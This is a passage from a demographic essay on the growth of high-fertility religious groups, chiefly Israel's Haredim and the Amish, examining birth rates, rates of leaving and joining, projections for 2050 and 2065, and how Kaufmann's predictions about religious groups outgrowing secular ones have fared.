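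If the rest of Israel's Jews had children at the European rate instead of 2.3 per woman, their growth would eventually be about 1.4 percentage points a year slower, and the growth gap with the Haredim would widen by the same amount. Unlike the Amish, whose neighbors have fewer children than replacement level, the Haredim live among people who have slightly more.

Arab Israelis, about a fifth of the population, had more children per woman than Haredim for most of the 1970s. Their rate has fallen to 2.6 in less than two generations.

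The latest news on births is mixed. Births to Jewish mothers rose by 2.6% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, according to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Jewish Births Surge in 2026, Defying Fertility Slump Across Wealthy World* (2026). That count combines Haredi and other Jewish mothers, so it does not show whether Haredi births rose. A study by the Taub Center, an Israeli social policy institute, found that fertility had fallen in all sectors since 2018, The Jerusalem Post reported. It also found that Israel's population growth had fallen to 0.9%, a record low, mainly because more people left the country than arrived, births stagnated and deaths rose.

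### The projections for 2050

Newspapers most often quote the CBS projection that 24.4% of Israelis will be Haredi in 2050. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* described it as one of the agency's most recent projections. It is still the latest available, but the CBS published it in 2018 from 2015 data. In its medium version, the Haredi share reaches 16% in 2030, 20% in 2040 and 32% in 2065. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Data and Facts on Haredi Recruitment July 2025* (2025) puts the number of Haredim on this path at 3.82 million in 2050.

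The projected rise in the Haredi share of Israel's population from 14.3% to 24.4% over 25 years implies that the Haredi population will grow about 2.6 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the population. At 14.3%, there is one Haredi for every six other Israelis, a ratio of 0.167. At 24.4%, the ratio is 0.323, which is 1.93 times as high. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1.93, about 0.66, by 25 years gives the 2.6-point gap. Cahaner and Malach's population figures for 2009 to 2025 show the same gap, so the projection in effect continues the recent difference in growth rates for another 25 years.

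The CBS projection would be hard to reach at present birth rates. It requires the Haredi population to grow by about 3.9% a year between 2023 and 2050. Regev and Miletzky estimate that births minus deaths now add 3.85% a year, but that growth falls to 3.45% after allowing for people who leave Haredi society and the smaller number who join it. The projection therefore holds if Haredi women continue to have about 6.2 children each and as many people join Haredi society as leave it. If 13.5% of young Haredim leave, as Regev and Miletzky assume, women would need to have about seven children each.

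Malach and colleagues forecast that Haredim will be 18% of Israel's population in 2040 and 22% in 2050, when they expect 12% fewer Haredim than the CBS does. A rise from 12.9% in 2025 to 22% in 2050 also implies that the Haredim grow 2.6 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the population, so the two forecasts disagree mainly about how many Haredim there are today. Malach and colleagues say the CBS is preparing new projections and that the preliminary results look similar to theirs.

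Comparing a current share from one method with a forecast from another gives a misleading rate of growth. News stories often compare today's 14% with the forecast of 22%, a gap of 8 points. Comparing 12.9% with 24.4% gives a gap of 11.5 points.

### How low could the share be in 2065?

Regev and Miletzky project much slower growth than the CBS does. If Haredi women continue to have 6.2 children on average, there would be 5.1 million Haredim in 2065, or about 23% of Israelis, compared with 32% in the CBS projection. The share falls to 21% at 5.8 births, 19% at 5.4 and 18% at 5. In every scenario, 13.5% of young Haredim leave and 1.5% of young non-Haredi Jews join. The second cut of 0.4 births removes more than twice as many people as the third, so the lower scenarios are best treated as rough.

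In the table, the 2025 share for Malach and colleagues and the 2050 shares for Regev and Miletzky are interpolations, and the growth gaps are calculated from the shares.

| Projection | 2025 | 2050 | 2065 | Growth gap, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, from 2015 data | 14.3% | 24.4% | 32% | 2.6 |
| Malach and colleagues | 12.9% | 22% | | 2.6 |
| Regev and Miletzky, 6.2 births per woman | 12.9% | 19% | 23% | 1.8 |
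| Regev and Miletzky, 5 births per woman | 12.9% | 16% | 18% | 1.1 |

All Israel News' *Despite world-leading fertility, Israel's demographic forecast shifts as ultra-Orthodox birthrates decline* attributes the lower forecast to falling births, people leaving and a smaller Haredi population today. Faster assumed growth in the rest of the population matters more than any of these. Regev and Miletzky assume that non-Haredi Jews will grow by 1.49% a year for forty years and Arabs by 2.34%, or about 1.7% for the two together. The CBS projection implies only about 1.1%, if Israel National News' *Israel hits 10.2 million as Independence Day nears* is right that the agency expects a total of just over 20 million people in 2065. This difference explains nearly half of the gap between the 32% and 23% forecasts. A lower starting share and slower Haredi growth explain about a quarter each.

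Regev and Miletzky defend the assumption by arguing that growth among non-Haredi Jews has not slowed in three decades. Malach and colleagues reply that it has clearly slowed in the last one. The birth rates support Malach and colleagues. With 2.3 children per woman and a replacement level of 2.1, each generation is about 10% larger than the last, which implies long-run growth of only 0.3% a year. A young age structure, longer lives and immigration can keep growth above that for a time, but probably not at 1.49% until 2065. The Arab rate has the same problem, because 2.6 births per woman imply long-run growth of about 0.7% a year.

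If everyone else instead grows by 1.1% a year, Regev and Miletzky's 5.1 million Haredim would be about 27% of Israelis in 2065, and the 3.8 million in their lowest scenario about 22%. In *The Future of Israel's Haredi Population*, the demographer Alex Weinreb told Kasnett that he expects Haredi births to settle at around five per family, as in the 1950s, rather than at three or four. If he is right, the 2065 share is unlikely to be much below 22% unless many more people leave. The CBS figure of 32% is probably too high, since it starts from a larger population than the records show and assumes that few or no people leave.

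Both institutes also have a stake in the forecasts. Malach and colleagues use them to argue that the state should make its support for Haredim conditional on work, military service and secular schooling. In his foreword to Regev and Miletzky's report, their institute's founder, Eli Paley, objects to using such data to "portray an entire population group as a threat". A high forecast helps Malach and colleagues' argument and a low one helps Paley's, although Malach and colleagues' figure is lower than the official one.

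Migration could make all of these forecasts wrong. Regev and Miletzky put the Haredim at 2.6% of Israelis in 1948, so their odds have grown by about 2.2 points a year since then, more slowly than in the recent past. One reason is mass immigration, especially from the Soviet Union in the 1990s, because most of the newcomers were not Haredi. If secular Israelis emigrate at a higher rate than Haredim, the Haredi share will rise faster than births alone would suggest.

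### Haredim outside Israel

Counts of Haredim outside Israel are rarer and less precise. Estimates from 2022 put the world's Haredi population at about 2.1 million, or one Jew in seven. About 700,000 lived in the United States, where the largest communities are in and around New York, and about 75,000 in Britain, which has the largest Haredi population in Europe. Haredim are only about 0.2% of the US population, not far above the Amish share. Their growth there can change the make-up of the Jewish community within decades, but Israel is the only country where they are numerous enough to change the make-up of the whole population that soon.

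## How much do people leaving hold these groups back?

People who leave a high-fertility group slow its growth and add to the rest of the population, so the group's share can stop rising well short of 100%. The share at which it stops rising is the group's ceiling share.

### Deriving the ceiling share

Let *a* be the number of children per woman in the group divided by two, *b* the same figure for everyone else, and *r* the group's retention. If the group makes up a share *s* of one generation, its children number a × s for each person in that generation, and a × r × s of them stay. Everyone else has b × (1 − s) children. The group's share of the next generation is therefore

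next share = (a × r × s) / (a × s + b × (1 − s))

The share stops changing when the bottom line equals a × r, because the whole population then grows exactly as fast as the group. Solving for *s* gives

ceiling share = (a × r − b) / (a − b)

Suppose women in the group have six children each and other women have 1.6, so that *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.8. With 85% retention the ceiling is (2.55 − 0.8)/2.2, or about 80%. If retention falls below *b*/*a*, here 27%, the group's share falls from the start, because its remaining members multiply more slowly than outsiders do. The table follows a group that begins at 1% of the population.

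| Retention | Growth per generation | Share after 4 generations | Share after 8 generations | Ceiling share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | × 2.55 | 45% | 79% | 80% |
| 50% | × 1.5 | 9% | 26% | 32% |
| 40% | × 1.2 | 4% | 11% | 18% |
| 25% | × 0.75 | 0.7% | 0.5% | none; falls towards 0 |

A group whose share of the population has reached its ceiling still gains members. With 40% retention, it grows by a fifth each generation. The rest of the population grows just as fast because the other 60% of the group's children join it, so the group's share stays the same.

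The formula holds birth rates and retention constant, gives everyone the same length of generation and ignores migration. It also assumes that leavers immediately have as few children as their new neighbours. If leavers had three children each and their children then had the majority's 1.6, the ceiling would drop from 80% to 75% with 85% retention, and from 32% to 24% with 50% retention. If the leavers' descendants kept having three children each indefinitely, the ceiling would be 70% with 85% retention. With 50% retention, the group's share would eventually shrink towards zero, because the leavers' descendants would multiply as fast as the group itself while also gaining half of its children.

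Outsiders who join matter mainly when a group keeps few of its own children. If 1.5% of outsiders' children joined in each generation, the ceilings of 80% and 32% would rise by about a percentage point or less. But the group that keeps only 25% of its children would settle at about 6% of the population instead of shrinking toward zero, because outsiders would be so numerous that even 1.5% of their children would be many recruits for a small group.

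### How many Amish leave?

The Amish retention figure of 85% or more does not count people who leave after baptism. The Young Center notes that a few do, at rates that vary by community.

The Amish probably lost a larger share of their young people in the past. The anthropologists Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran put losses at 10–15% in recent years and 18–24% in earlier generations. In a 1972 court case, Justice William Douglas cited a Pennsylvania church that had lost 30% of its young people and reports of losses as high as 50% elsewhere.

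The stricter churches keep more of their children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, which discusses a book on the Ohio Amish by Charles Hurst and David McConnell, gives figures for Ohio in 2005. The conservative Andy Weaver group kept 97% of its children, the Old Order 86% and the more lenient New Order 60%. The average across all groups was 83%. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports a similar range, from over 94% kept among more traditional families to about half among the most progressive.

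If all three Ohio groups had six children per woman, the Andy Weaver churches would multiply by 2.9 each generation and the New Order by 1.8. Differences in retention alone would therefore shift the Amish population towards the stricter churches, and the larger families in those churches add to the shift. Average retention would also rise over time, even if no church became better at keeping its young.

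At today's rate, departures delay the growth of the Amish as a whole more than they limit it. Assuming Amish women keep having six children each and other American women have 1.6, the Amish would make up half of the US population in about five generations if nobody left and about six if 85% stayed.

### How many Haredim leave?

Researchers have measured Haredi leaving by asking adults about their childhood, by following pupils through school records and by combining the two.

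The surveys ask adults how religious they are now and how religious their home was when they were 15. Out for Change, an organisation that helps people who leave Haredi society, used these questions in the Central Bureau of Statistics' Social Survey to compare generations. Tercatin reports in *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* that about 13% of people from Haredi homes who were born in 1957–1961 no longer call themselves Haredi. The figure is around 7.5% for those born over the following two decades, then rises steadily from 8.9% for people born in 1982–1986 to 12.5% for those born in 1997–2001. Most people who leave do so by 25, and some of the youngest group had not reached that age, so their figure may still rise.

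*Trends in Religiosity Among the Jewish Population in Israel*, a Taub Center study by Weinreb and Blass (2018), gives reasons to distrust such surveys. People may exaggerate how far they have moved towards or away from religion, and Haredim often refuse to answer. In 2006 Haredim made up about half of those who declined an interview, but under 6% of those who gave one. Weinreb and Blass expect people who became Haredi to be more willing to talk to interviewers than people who grew up Haredi, which would make joining look more common than it is.

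Weinreb and Blass also object that the samples are small. The 2012 survey reached only 178 people in their twenties who had grown up Haredi, of whom 91% had stayed, and they put the margin of error at 83% to 99%. The formula they cite gives a range half as wide, 87% to 95%, and pooling six years of surveys narrows it to roughly 90% to 93%. Chance error is therefore a smaller problem than they suggest, but a larger sample doesn't correct for people who refuse to answer.

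Weinreb and Blass instead used school records, which cover every child in Israel. They used Haredi birth rates to estimate how many children should have entered Haredi first grades, and found that enrollment fell short by a tiny amount on average but by 4–7% in 2013–2015. They then followed children born between 1992 and 2003 from first to eighth grade. About 90% of girls and 87% of boys who began in Haredi schools were still in them in eighth grade, and two-thirds of those who moved went to state-religious schools. After subtracting children who moved the other way, they estimated that Haredi society loses about 8% of its children by age 14. Parents make most of these decisions, before the age at which young people usually leave on their own. The Taub Center puts the loss over a whole generation at about 15%.

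School records can overstate how many people leave. Regev and Gordon (2021), in *Trends in Joining and Leaving the Ultra-Orthodox Sector*, a Hebrew-language study for the Israel Democracy Institute, point out that many religious families who are not Haredi choose a Haredi primary school because of cost or belief and a different kind of high school later. Their children look like leavers in the records although they were never Haredi. Weinreb and Blass reply that these families would also make Haredi first grades larger than the number of Haredi births predicts, and they found no such surplus. This answers the objection only if their estimate of Haredi births, which comes from the Social Survey's religious labels, is accurate.

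Regev and Gordon classified high schools by where the pupils' siblings had studied, and used the classification to identify adults from Haredi homes. They then checked how those adults described themselves in labour-force surveys. Of those aged 20 to 64, 13.3% no longer called themselves Haredi. As a check, they looked at where people from Haredi homes sent their own children to high school and got very similar results.

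| Source | Who counts as a leaver | Share leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Social Survey 2007–2012, ages 20–29, in Weinreb and Blass | Recalls a Haredi home at 15, no longer Haredi | 9% |
| Out for Change, born 1997–2001 | Recalls a Haredi home at 15, no longer Haredi | 12.5% |
| Weinreb and Blass | Net loss from birth to eighth grade | 8% |
| Regev and Gordon, ages 20–64 | Household attended Haredi high schools, no longer Haredi | 13.3% |

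Regev and Gordon's figure is higher than the survey figures for most age groups, probably because their method also counts people who attended Haredi schools but whose families never called themselves Haredi. They acknowledge that some of the leavers they count may come from such families, and that others may still live in Haredi communities. The 13.5% in the newest projections is close to their figure, but Eitan Regev is an author of both studies, so the second figure doesn't independently confirm the first. A range of 10% to 15% covers the recent evidence.

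### People who join, and their children

For a long time, enough people joined the Haredim to replace those who left, which has never been true of the Amish. Regev and Gordon estimated that in 2017 Israel had about 59,500 working-age Haredim who had not grown up Haredi and 53,400 former Haredim of the same ages. People born in the 1970s were the most likely to join and the least likely to leave. They were in their twenties when the Sephardi Haredi party Shas was gaining power and before the state cut child allowances in 2003. Among people born in 1993–1997, about ten times as many left as joined.

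At least 28% of leavers aged 19 to 25 were the children of joiners, people who had become religious as adults. Among Sephardi Haredim, 26.4% leave, compared with 8.6% of Litvaks and 5.4% of Hasidim. Sephardim are about a third of the Haredi population but 57% of its leavers. Part of the difference arises because most joiners are Sephardi, but Regev and Gordon also found high rates of leaving in long-established Sephardi families.

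At these rates of leaving and current birth rates, Hasidim multiply by about 3.3 each generation, Litvaks by 3.0 and Sephardi Haredim by 1.95. The Sephardi share of the three streams would fall from 34% to 24% in one generation, and that change alone would cut the overall rate of leaving from 12.6% to 10.8%. The recent rise in leaving could therefore reverse without any change in Haredi life, if leaving within each stream stops rising.

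Regev and Miletzky put Haredi growth 0.4 percentage points a year below the rate from births and deaths alone, because more people leave than join. Of every 100 young Haredim, 13 or 14 leave. Among non-Haredi Jewish children, 1.5% become Haredi, and since there are a little over two of these children for each Haredi child, they replace only about 3 of those who leave. The remaining loss is 10% a generation, or 0.4 points a year over 27 years.

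Over 40 years, that would leave about 15% fewer Haredim than if nobody left or joined. Regev and Gordon got nearly the same result by adding leavers and joiners to the official forecast, which lowered the 2065 figure from 6.78 million to 5.86 million. Weinreb and Blass cut the official projections for 2059 by about a third. That cut looks too large, because losing 15% a generation would shrink a population by only about a quarter in 50 years.

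The ceiling on the Haredi share of the population is too high to affect any of these forecasts. It is 78% if Haredi women have 6.2 children on average, 13.5% of Haredim leave, and other Israeli women have about 2.4 children. If Haredi fertility fell to five children per woman, the ceiling would still be 74%.

### What makes leaving difficult

Both groups end secular schooling early, which leaves young people poorly prepared for work outside their communities. The Amish fought for decades for the right to do this. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline*, they opened their first private school in Delaware in 1925. The timeline also records that more than 3,000 Amish and Mennonites signed a petition to Pennsylvania officials against a new school law in 1937.

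In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin had violated the religious freedom of Amish and conservative Mennonite families by requiring their children to attend school until 16. Three fathers had refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school beyond the eighth grade, and a local court had fined each of them five dollars. John Hostetler, a sociologist who had grown up Amish, testified that compulsory high school could destroy the Amish community. The state was concerned that children who later left would be unprepared. Chief Justice Warren Burger dismissed this concern as speculative, partly because he saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in part, thought that the children's own wishes should count. He cited losses of 30% and more to show that many did leave.

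The ruling removed a threat to retention, but nobody has measured how much it raised retention. Leaving school early cannot explain why some Amish churches retain more of their children than others, because Andy Weaver and New Order children alike usually stop at the eighth grade. Donald Kraybill, a leading scholar of the Amish, offers a different explanation in the MAP Ministry article. Conservative Amish live in more secluded places, and their restrictions make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. Progressive families live much like members of related churches that allow cars, so leaving is a smaller change for their children. Many New Order leavers may therefore join another conservative church with large families instead of the mainstream, in which case the ceiling formula overstates the group's prospects.

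Moving from farming to wage labour does not by itself seem to make more children leave the church. Greksa (2002) found that most men in the settlement in Geauga County, Ohio, had become wage labourers without any increase in the rate at which their children left. In Lancaster County, however, that rate had risen with the same change.

Language and marriage also tie people to the group. Amish children grow up speaking Pennsylvania Dutch, and many Hasidim, the Haredim least likely to leave, speak Yiddish at home. The Amish marry only fellow church members, so a young person must be baptised before marrying an Amish partner. Someone who leaves before baptism has broken no vow and is usually not shunned, so leaving is easiest in the years just before marriage. Weinreb and Blass call the same period the "dangerous years" for Haredim and expect later marriage to lengthen it.

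The Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute (2025), an Israeli social research centre, reports that leavers face an identity crisis, distance from family and community, and serious financial difficulty. In the Out for Change study, 58% of formerly Haredi men worked in low-skilled jobs, compared with 33% of Haredi men and 35% of other men. Only 10% of leavers said they had no contact with their parents, so family breakdown was less common than popular accounts suggest. Two-thirds still called themselves religious or traditional-religious, and 18% were secular. Since religious Israelis have more children than secular ones, these leavers probably have larger families than the average outsider, which would lower the ceiling a little.

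How hard it is to leave also depends on what the rest of society offers. *Migration Without a Passport* (Inbar, Levy-Zohar and Loef, 2025) recommends training social workers to specialise in helping former Haredim and creating routes into the army, higher education and careers. Such help would make leaving easier, so more people might leave. The long-run record supports this. Adar Anisman, who led the Out for Change research, attributes the fall in leaving after the 1960s to Haredi society closing itself off in the 1970s.

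### Does leaving select for people who stay?

Some writers think retention will rise by itself because each generation loses the people least suited to the group's way of life. Harpending and Cochran made this argument about the Amish, almost all of whom descend from about 200 founders in the eighteenth century. Very few outsiders have joined since. If a disposition to accept Amish life is partly inherited, departures remove some of the genes that work against it. They suggested this selection favours conscientiousness, respect for authority and attachment to community, and cited the falling rate of departure as evidence.

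Selection could in theory work that quickly. Suppose leaving depended on a single trait, 40% of the variation in that trait were genetic, and the 21% of young people with the least of it left. The next generation would be slightly more inclined to stay, so about 17% of them would leave, followed by about 14% of the generation after. That is close to the decline Harpending and Cochran described, but the 40% is an assumption, and real decisions to leave also depend on family, money and luck.

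But the decline has simpler explanations. Strict churches have grown faster than lenient ones, which raises average retention. The New Order separated from the Old Order only in the 1960s, too recently for selection to have produced the gap between 60% and 86% retention, although less committed families may have chosen the New Order. Selection also doesn't easily explain why the rate of leaving among the Haredim fell after the 1960s and has risen again among people born since the 1980s, because steady selection should only lower it. Changes in how closed Haredi society was, and the arrival of many joiners, fit that pattern better.

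Robert Rowthorn, an economist at Cambridge, asked in 2011 what happens to the inherited dispositions that leavers take with them. In his model, a gene makes people more likely to become or remain religious, but only religious culture determines how many children they have. As *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* describes it, believers marry only believers, and children start with their parents' belief but may later switch. Each of the four combinations of gene and belief has its own probability of switching.

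In Rowthorn's model, leaving lowers the final share of religious people and slows the spread of the gene, but does not stop it. Believers have more children and are more likely to carry the gene, so each generation contains more carriers. Those who leave bring the gene into the secular population, where it also becomes common. If believers keep having more children than others and marry mainly one another, the gene eventually predominates even if many people leave.

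The ceiling formula shows why leavers' ancestry matters so much. At the 32% ceiling with 50% retention, the whole population grows by half each generation, while the number of descendants of the original outsiders falls by a fifth. Outsiders would still be two-thirds of the population after five generations at the ceiling, but only about 4% of them would have no ancestors in the group, even if leavers never married into the old majority.

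If those families kept some inclination towards religion, more of them might return and the ceiling would rise. This is the least certain step. Rowthorn's result depends on assuming a gene for that inclination, with a constant effect, and a difference in births that lasts for many generations. Nobody has shown that Amish or Haredi leavers pass on a disposition strong enough to bring their grandchildren back.

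### Births against switching

Religious people have had more children than secular people in many countries, yet the secular share of the population has often grown. *Religion and Fertility*, a study of Finland, reviews evidence that fertility is highest among the most religious and often lowest among people with no affiliation. In France, the more secular regions began to have smaller families in the second half of the eighteenth century. Religious families have generally been larger since then, but about half of French adults under 60 reported no religion in a 2019–2020 government survey. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults with no religious affiliation rose from 16% in 2007 to 29% in 2023–2024.

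Pew's 2025 study of the world's religions found that people with no religion rose from 23.3% to 24.2% of the world's population between 2010 and 2020, even though they are older on average and have fewer children than others. Their share rose because many more people had left a religion, mostly Christianity, than had grown up without one and then joined.

The ceiling formula explains how both this record and Amish growth are possible. If religious women have 2.4 children and others 1.6, a much smaller gap than that between the Amish and their neighbours, the religious share falls whenever retention is below 67%. The Amish would lose share only if they kept less than 27% of their children. With this smaller gap, the ceiling on the religious share is 55% at 85% retention and 25% at 75% retention. A large church with a modest lead in births can therefore shrink as a share of the population at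 a rate of leaving that would still let the Amish share grow.

The Pew Research Center's *4 facts about religious switching within Judaism in Israel* reports that only about six in ten Israeli Jews raised as traditional, or as religious but not Haredi, still identify that way, compared with 93% of those raised secular. Overall, 15% of Israeli Jews had moved to a less observant group and 6% to a more observant one. The survey of 591 people included too few from Haredi homes to measure how many remain Haredi.

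Weinreb and Blass calculated that births alone would have raised first-grade enrolment in Israel's secular schools by about 18 pupils a year between 2001 and 2015. It actually rose by more than 1,200 a year. Most of the difference came from the children of immigrants and from Arab pupils in Jewish schools. Weinreb and Blass attributed only 200 to 250 children a year to families becoming less religious, so switching contributed to secular growth, but much less than migration did.

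Differences in birth rates have nevertheless greatly changed the relative sizes of churches. In 2001 the sociologists Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde examined why mainline churches, such as the Methodists and Presbyterians, had lost share among American Protestants to conservative ones. They simulated the effect of births alone and found that conservative women's larger and earlier families explained about three-quarters of the shift among people born between 1903 and 1973. Conversions from mainline to conservative churches, which many observers had thought were behind the shift, had not increased. But fewer people were moving from conservative to mainline churches, so more children raised in conservative churches stayed in them.

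This finding is consistent with the growth of the unaffiliated because it concerns the balance between conservative and mainline Protestants. Conservatives could gain on mainline churches through births while both lost people to no religion. Hout and colleagues already saw more people leaving religion altogether in the later generations they studied, but this explained only a small part of the mainline decline.

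## Do high birth rates last long enough to make such groups the majority?

The ceiling share is based on the assumption that birth rates hold steady for many generations, and the main dispute about the future of high-fertility groups is whether they can. *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), by the political scientist Eric Kaufmann, makes the best-known case that some groups will keep having large families long enough to change whole societies. His argument can now be checked against some years of evidence.

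### Kaufmann's argument

Kaufmann's case rests on four premises. Secular people in rich countries have too few children to replace themselves. Fundamentalist women in the same countries keep having large families even as their incomes and schooling rise. Most of those children stay in the group. Moderate believers drift out of religion, leaving a religious population that is increasingly strict. If all four premises hold for long enough, strict groups gain more people through births than they lose to secular society. According to the Wilson Center's *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, Kaufmann said at the book's launch that this might reverse the spread of secularism within a century.

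Speaking to New Humanist, Kaufmann called such groups "endogenous growth sects". They keep strong boundaries against outsiders, try to live apart and marry one another, and they grow by having many children and retaining them rather than by converting other people. Jason Collins's review of his book, *Kaufmann’s Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, gives two of the book's examples. The Old Order Amish had grown from 5,000 people in 1900 to almost a quarter of a million, and Orthodox Jews made up 17% of British Jews but had three-quarters of the births. Kaufmann compared the process to insects developing resistance to the pesticide DDT, with secularism removing lukewarm believers and leaving a core that it cannot affect.

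He did not claim that every religious minority would keep having large families. In the MercatorNet interview *Shall the religious inherit the earth?*, he expected the birth rates of Muslims in Western Europe to fall to those of their neighbours by 2030. He still expected their share of the population in most West European countries to rise from 2–6% to 10–25% by 2100, because they were young and few of them left the religion or married outside it. The forecast depends mostly on their young age structure.

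### How the predictions turned out

Isabel Juniewicz's *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks the book against data that mostly end around 2020. The book's title combines several claims, so Juniewicz judges each one separately. The last column of the table adds evidence from studies described in earlier sections.

| Claim | Juniewicz's verdict | Newer evidence |
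|---|---|---|
| Within a religion, strict groups outgrow moderate ones | Fairly strong support | Haredim are 16% of Israel's Jews but about 31% of Jewish children under five |
| Within a country, strict groups outgrow everyone else | Weak support, except for the Haredim in Israel | The Haredi growth gap is still two points or more a year |
| Worldwide, religious people outgrow the non-religious | Probably true in the medium term, because Africa is growing | People with no religion rose from 23.3% to 24.2% of the world between 2010 and 2020 |
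| World population keeps growing | Doubtful | Births per woman worldwide are now close to replacement level |

The newer figures weaken the third claim. Juniewicz expected the non-religious share of the world's population to shrink because many non-religious people live in East Asia, where birth rates are low. That may still happen, but from 2010 to 2020 people leaving Christianity more than offset the effect of those low birth rates.

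In the United States, Kaufmann expected growth among evangelical Protestants, Hispanic Catholics, Mormons, Old Order Anabaptists (the Amish, the Hutterites and the Old Order Mennonites) and the Quiverfull movement, whose members refuse birth control and hope for as many children as God sends. Juniewicz found that births and retention had fallen in all of these groups except the Old Order Anabaptists.

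Quiverfull was too small to matter through births alone. It had tens of thousands of members in 2010, and Juniewicz calculated that even if they doubled every 18 years, they would be less than 1% of Americans in 2100. Kaufmann hoped the movement would influence a much larger number of Christian home-schoolers. But only 2.8% of American pupils were taught at home in 2019, slightly less than in 2007, and only 16% of home-schooling parents in a 2016 survey gave religious instruction as their main reason. The movement's leading organisation, Vision Forum, closed after its head resigned over an affair in 2013.

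The mistake about Hispanic Catholics came partly from how fertility was measured. In the 1990s and 2000s their total fertility rate was between 2.6 and 3, but these women ended up having only 2.2 to 2.6 children on average. Many immigrants have a child soon after arriving, when couples reunite, and the total fertility rate is calculated as if that burst of births would continue throughout their lives. Hispanic fertility has since fallen below replacement level, and fewer than half of Hispanic teenagers call themselves Catholic.

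Juniewicz made exceptions for the Haredim and the Old Order Anabaptists because they were the only groups in the book for which she could verify both large families and high retention. She was less confident about the Amish, who would need three or four more doublings to reach 1% of the US population. She expected rising farmland prices to have lowered their births, their retention or both by then. The Haredim seemed better placed because they like living in cities, and she thought they could plausibly become a majority in Israel sometime in the next century.

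Newer data support the exceptions but change some details. She put Old Order Anabaptist families at around five children, whereas the best recent study finds just over six births per Amish woman. She described Haredi fertility as steady at 6.5, while the estimate based on government records is 6.2. Starting from 12.9% in 2025, the Haredim would pass half of Israel's population around 2100 if they kept growing 2.6 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, and around 2130 if the gap were 1.8 points. People leaving the community would make both dates somewhat later. Either date requires three or four more generations of very large families.

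### Groups whose birth rates fell

Several other groups once seemed as likely to keep growing as the Haredim do now. Kaufmann quoted the sociologist Rodney Stark's projection of 63 million Mormons by 2080. Stark assumed the church would grow 30% a decade, which looked conservative because it had averaged over 40% since 1830. By the church's own count, membership grew only 18% between 2010 and 2020, from 14.1 million to 16.7 million.

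Juniewicz calls this a dramatic shortfall. Growth has slowed, but the projection has not failed yet. Growing 30% a decade to reach 63 million in 2080 implies about 13 million members in 2020, and the church had more than that. At 18% a decade, it would fall behind Stark's projection in the 2040s and have about 46 million members in 2080. Even 18% may be hard to keep up. The number of children added to the church's rolls fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic cut it to 65,000.

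The best birth statistics on Mormons come from Utah, where they make up roughly two-thirds of the population. A chart from the Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute (2025), a research centre at the University of Utah, shows 4.30 births per woman in the state in 1960, against 3.61 nationally. The institute's *Utah’s fertility level falls below replacement level* (2019) puts the state's rate at 2.026 in 2018, after 11 straight years of decline. Its *Utah’s fertility rate dropped to 1.801 in 2023* (2025) compares that 1.801 with a national rate of 1.621 and reports that Utah fell from fourth among the states to tenth in a single year. Utah's rate was 19% above the national rate in 1960 and 11% above it in 2023.

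Newcomers who are not Mormon account for some of the fall in Utah's birth rate, but probably not most of it. Juniewicz found that among Utah's larger counties, those with more Mormons had higher birth rates, but rates fell in parallel in all of them. By 2020 Utah County, which is almost 90% Mormon, had fewer births per woman than the more mixed Salt Lake County did in 2010. Most counties are still above replacement level, according to Utah Business (2025), but the populous ones, which count most toward the state's average, are not. Emily Harris, a demographer at the Gardner Institute, told Boise State Public Radio (2025) that birth rates in Western states had more room to fall because they had been so high, and that steeply rising house prices also played a part.

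The Hutterites, Anabaptists who farm in communal colonies on the Canadian and American prairies, live apart and teach their children in the colony, but this insularity has not kept their birth rate from falling. Women who finished having children around 1950 had borne more than ten each on average, so many that demographers still use Hutterite rates as a standard for births without family limitation. Juniewicz cites studies that put recent fertility among Old Order Anabaptists, including the Hutterites, at around five, and evidence that some members now use contraception. Holding property in common did not prevent the fall either, although it means that a couple does not pay for another child out of its own pocket. Five children per woman is still enough for rapid growth.

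Laestadian Lutherans, a Nordic revivalist movement, had about 5.5 children per woman in Finland in the 1980s. Finland does not record births by religious movement, so Juniewicz looked at Larsmö, a town of about 5,500 people with many Laestadians. Births there in 2019 and 2020 implied between 3 and 3.5 children per woman, compared with 1.37 in Finland as a whole, and the town's population was doubling every 45 years. Many of its young people moved away at adulthood, though she could not tell whether they had left the faith or only the town.

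Dutch orthodox Calvinists have neither declined nor grown much. In Urk and Staphorst, two of their strongholds, births had been flat for 30 years, while births in the Netherlands as a whole had fallen by about 15%. Their party, the SGP, has stayed at around 2% of the national vote.

French Canadians kept large families for much longer. They spoke their own language, mostly married one another and sent their children to schools run by the Catholic Church. Some nationalists spoke of a "revenge of the cradle" against the British conquest. Yet Canada's censuses counted people of French origin as 31% of the population in 1871 and 30% in 1961, because large families had only offset English-speaking immigration and the departure of French Canadians to New England's factories. Quebec's fertility rate then fell from about four children per woman in the late 1950s to about two in 1970 and fewer than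 1.4 in 1987. In the 1960s the provincial government was taking over schools and hospitals from the church, and churchgoing fell steeply.

Some Israelis used to forecast that Muslims would end the country's Jewish majority. Muslim women in Israel had around nine children each in the 1960s. Arab Israelis, most of whom are Muslim, now have 2.6 children per woman, and Juniewicz found that Jewish women had come to have more children than Muslim women. The forecasters assumed that a very high birth rate would last, but it fell by more than two-thirds within two generations.

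A group's share of the population can keep rising after its birth rate falls. Catholics in Northern Ireland once had much larger families than Protestants, but a Discover review of Kaufmann's book noted that the gap had closed and that a Catholic majority was approaching only through demographic inertia. The 2021 census counted more people of Catholic than Protestant background for the first time, 45.7% against 43.5%, but neither group was a majority.

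### What the falls have in common

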